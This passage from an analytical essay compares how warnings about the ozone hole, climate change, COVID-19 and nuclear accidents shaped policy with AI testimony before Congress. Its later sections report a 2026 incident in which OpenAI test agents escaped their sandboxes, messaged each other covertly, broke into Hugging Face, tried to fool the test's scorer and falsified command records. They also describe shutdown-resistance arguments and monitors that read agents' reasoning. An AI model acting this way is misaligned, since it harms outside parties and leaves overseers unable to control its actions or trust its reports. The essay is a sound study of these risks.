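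To separate the effect of the orders from the effect of fear, they compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. Across these comparisons, the orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points. When some places lifted their orders, business recovered by a similarly modest amount.

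Visits also fell further in counties that had reported more deaths, and customers shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones, which suggests that people were responding to the danger of infection. But the method can't capture anything that affected both sides of a border. If an order in Illinois frightened people in Iowa, the comparison would understate the order's effect. It also can't separate people's reactions to the official counts from their reactions to pictures of Italian hospitals or instructions from their employers.

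Lockdowns may still have been useful. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Syverson points out that people weigh their own risk of falling ill but don't fully account for the risk of infecting others. They may therefore take fewer precautions than would be best for everyone.

Party mattered here too, but much less. In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used similar phone data and adjusted for local policy, population density, cases and deaths. In the week of 6 April, strongly Republican counties had 11.5% more visits to shops, restaurants and other places than strongly Democratic ones. By the week of 11 May, the difference was 15.2%. The April difference equalled only 6.5% of the total fall in visits since January.

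County data can't show which residents stayed home, so Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 people. Strong Democrats said they had cut their contact with others by 72%, and strong Republicans by 68%. When asked how many new cases the country would confirm in April, strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 on average and strong Republicans about 174,000. Paying people for accurate answers didn't noticeably shrink this gap, so respondents probably believed their predictions and weren't just answering out of party loyalty.

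The four-point difference in behaviour is much smaller than the 54-point difference over global warming. The two figures measure different things, and Republicans might have expressed much more doubt about the virus than their behaviour suggested. But being wrong about the virus could kill someone within weeks, whereas being wrong about the climate has almost no consequences for an individual voter. It would therefore make sense for people to rely more on evidence when judging the virus and more on party leaders when judging the climate.

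### Windows and focusing events

Even when a signal changes public opinion, a law needs someone to write it and a majority to pass it. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why some problems lead to new laws and others don't. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, summarises his account in a post about disasters and treaties. A "policy window" opens when people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the political mood is favourable. The window is usually brief, and someone has to take advantage of it. Kingdon called such people "policy entrepreneurs".

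Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the events that open these windows. He calls an event a *focusing event* if it is sudden, fairly rare, and either does harm or suggests that greater harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time as the public. Such an event pushes an issue up the agenda and gives a new argument to groups that already wanted change. If no organised group is pressing for change, attention may fade before anyone passes a law.

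A nuclear accident easily meets this definition, but global warming doesn't, because it doesn't happen on a particular day. Hansen's 1988 testimony came during a heatwave and drought, which provided an event that the temperature record did not. This may be why so many reporters focused on the drought.

People also tend to draw a narrow lesson from a focusing event. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by a group that researches the future of AI, records that a 1990 law phased in double hulls for oil tankers. Public concern about climate change was rising around the same time, but this seems mostly unrelated to the spill, which showed that tankers can leak but gave little evidence about the danger of burning oil.

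Extreme weather hasn't had a similar effect on climate law. The political scientist Sam Rowan found that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to produce climate policy reforms at any level of government (reported in Grossmann 2023, *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*).

### Five conditions for a treaty

The Option Space asks a narrower question: when does a shock lead governments to make an international agreement? It compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and concludes that an agreement is more likely under five conditions:

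- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Political interests favour cooperation.
- Solutions are ready to use.

The two nuclear accidents fit this well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The US tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body. AI Impacts adds that regulation was already getting stricter and that companies had already cancelled many planned reactors. Other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty, since it had not harmed them and the US could fix the failures itself.

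The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. The industry also founded a worldwide association modelled on the American inspection body created after Three Mile Island.

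These modest treaties required a country to tell its neighbours about an accident, but they didn't restrict reactors the way the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs. Governments can agree much more quickly to share information than to give up a product.

The ozone hole is a weaker example than The Option Space suggests. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what was causing the hole, so clear attribution can't have been necessary. The Option Space also says DuPont already had profitable alternatives to CFCs, but the company was still waiting for refrigeration substitutes in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. The prospect of a treaty may have helped to produce the substitutes, rather than the reverse.

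COVID-19 caused far more harm across borders than Chernobyl, and the World Health Organization already existed. But governments disagreed about where the virus came from, and relations between the US and China were poor. Countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and took over three years to finish it. The 2025 agreement has no direct means of enforcement and leaves the sharing of pathogens unresolved, and the United States is not taking part. Whether this is a success for the five conditions depends on whether such a weak agreement counts.

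### What Fukushima adds

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima plant in Japan, and several reactors lost their cooling. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had. Although the IAEA still existed and nobody seriously disputed what had happened, governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

The five conditions can explain this, because the serious harm was mostly confined to Japan. Another explanation is that the treaties on notification and assistance had existed since 1986, so governments no longer had that gap to fill. Both explanations fit, and one case isn't enough to choose between them.

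The Fukushima accident also led to national changes that a count of treaties would miss. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany decided to close its reactors permanently and finished doing so in 2023. German opponents of nuclear power had campaigned for decades, so they were ready to press their case when the accident happened. A distant accident can therefore be enough to change national law if it supports one side of a long-running argument.

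The bigger weakness is how The Option Space chose its cases. It picked well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention, including some that led to little cooperation. But disasters often become famous because of what governments did about them, so a list of famous shocks will leave out many that nobody acted on. Five conditions are also a lot to draw from four cases, because many other sets of conditions would fit them just as well. The post calls its list "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

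Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people credit a famous shock with whatever came next. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention, an earlier ozone treaty, among the results of the ozone hole's discovery, but governments adopted it in March 1985, two months before the British team published its findings.

A fairer test would choose events without regard to their political consequences, for example by including every nuclear accident with the top severity rating. There have been two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and only Chernobyl led to a binding treaty.

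### Ozone, warming and COVID-19 compared

| | Ozone hole | Global warming | COVID-19 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone predict the observation? | Chemists predicted gradual ozone loss from CFCs, but nobody predicted a hole over Antarctica | Yes, including the approximate rate of warming and the cooling of the stratosphere | Yes, Messonnier predicted spread within the US, but not how severe it would be |
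| Did anyone attribute it, and how long after detection? | Yes, to CFCs, after about three years | Yes, to greenhouse gases. Hansen claimed detection and attribution together in 1988, and the IPCC called the human cause likely in 2001 | Yes, to the virus, almost at once. Where the virus came from is still in dispute |
| Who accepted what, and when? | Governments accepted the general risk by 1987, and specialists and DuPont accepted the cause in 1988. Some legislators still rejected it in 1995 | Most specialists accepted the human cause by 2001. In 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans do | Most governments and much of the public accepted the spread by mid-March 2020, but not the same view of its severity or the right response |
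| How much lead time remained? | None to prevent the hole, but decades to prevent far greater losses | None for the warming so far. Future warming still depends on emissions | Too little to prevent a large epidemic, but enough to reduce deaths |

In all three cases, the signal that persuaded people was already part of the harm. The ozone was disappearing, the planet had warmed, and people were catching the virus. By the time people accepted the warnings, they could only limit the damage.

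Governments didn't need proof of the cause to restrict CFCs, and having it for global warming didn't keep the US endangerment finding in place.

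## What AI witnesses told legislatures, and which claims can be checked

Molina and Rowland named the gases that would destroy ozone, and Hansen gave senators projections that people could later compare with measured temperatures. Witnesses who have warned Congress about AI have usually been less specific, partly because they describe systems that nobody has built.

Some of the best-known warnings came at three hearings of one Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In May 2023 it heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Christina Montgomery of IBM. In July 2023 the witnesses were Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In September 2024 they included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff.

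Much of the testimony concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as smart as a human. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) said that many people inside the leading companies expected AGI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Senators could check what these people expected by asking them, but checking whether they were right is much harder. Toner said that experts disagreed wildly and that no "high-quality, neutral methodology to adjudicate between views" existed.

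### Dated, undated and catastrophe-only claims

Some predictions in the testimony give a date and an observable outcome, and others give an outcome but no date. Only the catastrophe itself would fully confirm the rest.

| Claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | Amodei: within two to three years, AI without safeguards could let many more people attempt biological attacks | AI that gives many more people this ability by July 2026 | Good evidence that AI of that date gives them little help |
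| Undated | Amodei: testers will probably pass a system as safe and turn out to be wrong | One clear case | Nothing by any particular date |
| Catastrophe-only | Bourgon: people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI | Losing control | Building such AI and staying in control of it for a long time |

A dated prediction is hard to check if its outcome is vague. In August 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a federal advisory committee that misuse of AI could directly threaten democracy and national security within one to three years (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). That period is over, but whether he was right depends on what counts as a threat. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that the company expected truly transformative technology by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than three months away, and he and a sceptic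 could easily interpret "transformative" differently.

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) uses OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which economists could at least try to measure. But Saunders only called it "plausible" that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, so he may still have been right even if September 2027 passes without it.

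Some statements had neither a date nor a definite outcome. In July 2023, Bengio reminded the senators of Altman's warning to them that if the technology went wrong, "it could go terribly wrong". It is hard to imagine an observation that would count against this claim.

The senators also remembered some claims as more definite than they were. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, telling the July witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio had written that human-level AI might take anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades, and he repeated this in his reply. Hansen's supporters had likewise credited him with more certainty about the cause of global warming than he had expressed.

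### Why loss of control is unlike the ozone hole

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. In December 2023, he argued in a statement for a Senate forum that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

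Bengio had described how this might happen in his July testimony, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). Developers can't spell out everything they want from an AI system, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every circumstance. A system pursuing the goal it was given may work out that it can't succeed if someone switches it off, and so try to prevent that. If it is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it.

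Researchers can check parts of this argument on existing systems, for example whether an AI system ever resists being switched off. They can't check the last step, in which people permanently lose control of AI, in the same way, because confirmation would come too late to prevent the harm. The ozone hole was serious damage, but scientists could still fly aircraft through it and governments could still sign a treaty.

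A smaller failure would be more useful, but also more ambiguous. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control and they shut it down a day later. Bourgon could say that a more capable system would have prevented the shutdown, and a sceptic could answer that the developers had shown they could cope. Scientists were able to use the ozone chemistry they had confirmed over Antarctica to calculate what more chlorine would do elsewhere. Nobody has a comparable theory for using a weaker AI system's failure to calculate what a more capable one would do.

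Ozone researchers also knew which gases to measure. Russell told the senators in his written testimony that AI researchers have no equivalent. He said nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit "just those systems that present an existential risk", or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He proposed that regulators instead remove a system from the market if it copies itself or breaks into other computers. People can observe both behaviours, but Russell warned that a system that does neither may still be unsafe.

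Putting a probability on the catastrophe doesn't make the claim much easier to check. Toner quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Suppose a sceptic says 1%, and no catastrophe ever happens. The sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 99%, and Amodei gave it 75–90%:

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 and 0.99 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3

The likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is therefore at most about 1.3, so even a permanently safe future would be very weak evidence that Amodei's estimate was too high. Bengio suggested at the hearing that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. That is also hard to check, because the absence of a rogue AI is compatible with almost any starting probability.

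In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) called long-term AI risks abstract and distant, and suggested approaching them by working on nearer risks "that serve as practice for them". He spent most of his time on biology.

### Amodei's claim about biological attacks

Amodei told the subcommittee that people are safer partly because some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack isn't available on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply this knowledge. They found that 2023 systems could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a "substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces".

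The written version added the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". In his spoken opening statement, he left this out and said that AI would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Near the end of the hearing, he named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". He also said things would go badly without restraints on what people could do with AI, so it seems fair to treat the condition as part of the claim.

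The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. Amodei predicted only that more people would be able to attempt an attack, so an absence of attacks would be weak evidence against his prediction. Very few people want to kill on that scale, and AI companies have added safeguards that are supposed to stop those who do. A fair check has to measure how much AI helps people attempt an attack when the safeguards are off.

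The most direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. The researchers gave 153 novices biology tasks. Some could use the AI systems available in mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed it with AI and five without.

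Too few people finished for this comparison to detect a moderate effect. The researchers later combined results across tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

The trial does count against a very large effect. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 of them would have finished, but only four did. This is good evidence against the view that the systems of mid-2025 could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

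But those systems date from the very start of the period Amodei's claim covers, which also includes everything released in the following year. His claim was also not only about novices. Someone with a biology degree but no specialist training could gain much more from AI than a novice, because they already know how to handle the equipment.

Anthropic has assessed its own newer models against two thresholds. The lower one is for AI that could significantly help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one is for novel weapons. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In its June 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it also said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups.

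This assessment fits Amodei's warning better than the trial does, but "significant help" is a weaker standard than filling in all the missing pieces. It also concerns well-resourced groups, who weren't his main worry because they could already hire experts. Anthropic, which made the assessment, has some reason to want its chief executive to look right and its products to look safe. Outsiders can read the assessment but can't easily repeat it, so a sceptic has good grounds for not treating it as a signal.

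Saunders's testimony shows how loosely people use these standards. In September 2024 he called a new OpenAI system the first to show "steps towards biological weapons risk", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Amodei had reported "the first, nascent signs of risk" in existing systems 14 months earlier. Each may have been right by his own company's tests, but the two statements can't be compared on a common scale.

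A larger trial could mostly settle Amodei's claim, but it would have to use systems from mid-2026 with their safeguards switched off and include people with different amounts of training. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, so the claim is still open although its deadline has passed. Even a clear result would leave some room for argument, because Amodei never said how large a risk he meant by "substantial".

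### Witnesses who thought the fears were overstated

In September 2023 William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction and that people would always decide how much power to give AI. The first claim was true of the AI systems of 2023, and Bengio would probably have agreed, since he had told the senators that human-level AI did not yet exist. A single permanent loss of control would refute the second claim, but no number of safe years could confirm it, which is the opposite of the problem with Bourgon's claim.

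Russell's doubts about chatbots were easier to check. In the same testimony where he warned of human extinction, he said that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, still couldn't reliably add large numbers, which anyone could test right away. He also said that their design kept them from deliberating at length before answering, which made complex plans difficult. These limits were real, but they didn't last. By September 2024, according to Saunders, OpenAI's newest system had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious international computer science competition to winning a gold medal.

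Russell also thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves. He attached no date to this claim, and "by themselves" makes it very hard to refute. If AGI arrives after companies have also improved their training methods, he can credit those improvements.

In May 2023, Montgomery disagreed with Altman and Marcus mainly about policy. PBS's *Watch live* reported that she asked Congress for "precision regulation" and opposed proposals they had made. A measurement might show that a risk is real without showing whose plan was better.

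Russell warned the senators against trusting confident dismissals. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea that people could unlock the energy of the atom within 25 or 30 years "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about this in the newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Russell chose this story because Rutherford was wrong, but confident predictions of rapid progress fail too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites, among other examples, the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s. He concluded that the pace of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

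Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society largely because they hold different views of how technology develops over the long run. Their evidence is what both sides have written, so it can't show how many experts would change their minds after seeing a particular test result. But their argument would explain why some disputes continue despite new data. Someone who expects technologies to level off and someone who expects each one to speed up the next can accept the same measurements of today's AI and still make very different predictions about the coming decades.

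## Incidents involving AI systems as evidence

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. No person had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI began shutting them down on the day it noticed, and nobody was hurt. People who had warned Congress about losing control of AI could cite the breach as evidence, but it did so little damage that people who thought such fears exaggerated could cite it too.

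Some other well-known incidents were of a different kind, in which people used AI to attack somebody.

### People who attack with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of key decisions.

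In a smaller case, an attacker used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, described the attack to a Senate subcommittee (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thought AI was making attacks faster and easier, but not necessarily creating new kinds.

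Both cases support warnings about misuse, but they provide very little evidence about loss of control, because the AI did more or less what its users wanted. Spies and criminals would use a good hacking tool whether or not future AI will escape human control, so the likelihood ratio for loss of control is close to 1.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, began with a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI used the test to measure how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions allowed the agent to use only one specified flaw.

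The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to know the most they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in shared software, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there.

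The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one of them gave out hundreds of assignments. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

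The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process data for Hugging Face, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for its internal systems, according to OpenAI's technical report. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes an account saying that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed related to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says this didn't affect its customers.

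Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack "end to end" but that the company didn't know which model was behind it. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

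Attribution therefore took five days, compared with about three years for the ozone hole. But it depended on OpenAI having the records and coming forward, because Hugging Face's own evidence showed that an AI had attacked it but not whose AI it was.

### Loss of control, or a badly guarded test?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes the danger evident to people who doubted it. The company says today's models are capable enough for loss-of-control incidents to happen. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, used the same term for recent agent incidents in Senate testimony.

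A lot of evidence supports this reading. The agents ignored an explicit limit on how they could solve their tasks, escaped from their sandboxes and cooperated without permission. They also broke into other computers, and in 2023 Stuart Russell had proposed to senators that regulators withdraw any AI system that does so.

The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. It gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking task with the safeguards off, and some of them could run for days. It also didn't run the monitors it uses elsewhere to check agents' written reasoning.

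OpenAI also missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. Agents had first left each other notes in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared software. OpenAI rebuilt the software, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day.

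OpenAI later found that the rate at which its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the normal ChatGPT set-up. It also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team over a day before the breach. That claim is less impressive because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, nobody disputes that much better security was possible.

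The two readings are partly compatible, because a badly guarded test can also reveal something worrying about the agents that escape from it. Poor security explains how they got out, but not why they went on to attack another company.

### What the agents were after

METR and Redwood looked for an answer in about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions along with its written reasoning. The "motives" they report are reasons that agents wrote down, and nobody knows how closely these match whatever produced the behaviour. For the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, the investigators tagged every reason that appeared:

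| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the test's scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to get at the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or records.

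Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their flags straight away.

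OpenAI puts slightly more emphasis on looking up solutions online, which it names as a primary driver, though it also says that reasoning about the scorer kept the agents going. Copying solutions is cheating, but learning how to fool the scorer is also an attack on the means of catching cheating. METR's figures favour this second, more worrying explanation, though METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An AI system also assigned the tags, and the investigators had no time to check them closely.

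This incident fits the first part of the argument about loss of control that Yoshua Bengio gave the Senate in 2023. A system pursued the goal it was given in a way that its developers hadn't foreseen and didn't want.

Several of these agents deliberately ended or endangered their own runs to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit the next part of Bengio's argument, that such a system would resist being switched off. METR also found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, although they often tried to get past automated checks. The closest thing to a general pursuit of power was the agents' interest in shared infrastructure and credentials, which appeared in 66 of the 100 transcripts but was seldom the main reason for joining.

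The finding is also evidence against the view that the incident was only a lapse in security. In the transcripts that METR read, agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical. One acknowledged this and continued anyway, because "task impossible, peers doing it". The transcripts contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

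A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it amounted to manipulating a person. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for several hours joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had also falsified the record of a command they ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but they affect how much anyone can trust such records. The agents didn't seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, but that protection may not last. When a senator asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI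 model that they couldn't fully understand.

METR acknowledges several weaknesses in its investigation. Three people had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although METR says any important removals were noted. The agreed scope did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

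The breach is very strong evidence for one claim in the chain, that capable agents will sometimes pursue a goal by breaking rules they can state correctly. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that people will permanently lose control of AI. Malo Bourgon, who expects such a loss, would have predicted incidents like this one, but so would a sceptic who thinks that companies will make mistakes with a new technology and learn from them.

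If serious incidents stop once companies repair the known faults, the sceptic looks right. So far they haven't stopped. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, another of its agents got around an internet restriction during a training run.

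A growing list of incidents is hard to interpret. As with COVID-19 cases, the number found depends on how hard people look, and companies have looked harder since July. They also run far more agents than they did a year ago. But Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that many incidents never become public. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate is rising without knowing how many agents were running and how closely anyone was watching them.

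### Eight criteria for a warning shot

Even strong evidence may not lead to action. A group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI have proposed eight criteria for whether a warning shot will produce an effective response. They overlap with Birkland's account of focusing events and with the five conditions for international agreements. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, they give a mixed result:

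| Criterion | What it asks | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Is the event plausible? | Yes, it happened |
| Timely | Does it come while people can still prevent the catastrophe? | Probably |
| Visceral | Does it make a strong impression? | Weakly |
| Sudden | Does it happen over a short period? | Yes |
| Unexpected | Does it surprise the people who need convincing? | Partly |
| Attribution | Do people see AI as the cause? | Yes |
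| Backlash | Does it turn people against further AI development? | Partly |
| Response available | Is a policy ready, with people to argue for it? | Yes, but supporters of action want different policies |

An event that has already happened automatically passes the test of likelihood. Whether it was timely depends on how long a catastrophe can still be prevented, and people disagree about that. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years may think July 2026 was already late.

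The breach was least effective at making an impression. It didn't interrupt any service that ordinary people rely on, and most have probably never used Hugging Face. By contrast, the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to queues at petrol stations. The agents' excited messages to each other were memorable, but people had to read a technical report to find them.

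The incident was certainly sudden. The main attack lasted about three days, and the public knew whose agents were responsible eight days after it ended. AI was also clearly the cause, since both companies said so.

The attack surprised some people more than others. Hugging Face wrote that it matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, so security specialists had less reason to change their minds. OpenAI's leaders evidently hadn't expected it. Hundreds of agents organising themselves was probably new to nearly everyone.

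The breach turned some people against AI development, but it gave others a reason to want more AI. Hugging Face had used AI to detect the attack. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers and advised other companies to have one ready, which is sensible advice but has nothing to do with slowing AI down.

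The proposers' own position affects the backlash criterion most. They count hostility towards AI development as a success and investment in protection as a diversion. This makes sense if only a halt will work. But if the breach was mainly a failure of test security, better sandboxes and monitoring would be the right response, yet they would still count as a failure under the criteria.

Their attribution criterion has a similar problem. It requires people to believe that AI caused the event, and the proposers say it isn't critical whether AI actually did. Suppose a city loses power for a week and everyone wrongly blames an AI system. The blackout could meet all eight criteria without being evidence for or against the warnings. The criteria help predict a political reaction, but they don't measure the strength of evidence.

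### What people said and what became binding

The political reaction to the breach was fast. By early October it had produced plenty of proposals and promises but very little that anyone has to obey:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | OpenAI, for as long as it chooses |
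| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation into OpenAI | It seeks information and sets no rules |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Nobody legally |
| 29 September | A campaign group sues OpenAI | OpenAI, if the court grants an injunction |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Nobody |
| 5 October | The New York City Council holds a hearing on AI risk | Nobody |

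Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role. Under the bill, as Stan (2026) describes it in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, developers of the most powerful systems would have to report incidents, preserve the records, and keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting two other senior officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

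Such a switch may not have prevented the breach. OpenAI could already stop its agents and did so once it understood what was happening, but by then they had finished attacking Hugging Face. The duty to report incidents might have helped more, since OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much stronger bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week over safety, so it is hard to say how much of the reaction was due to the breach. The same report says that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies and that even narrow attempts have failed.

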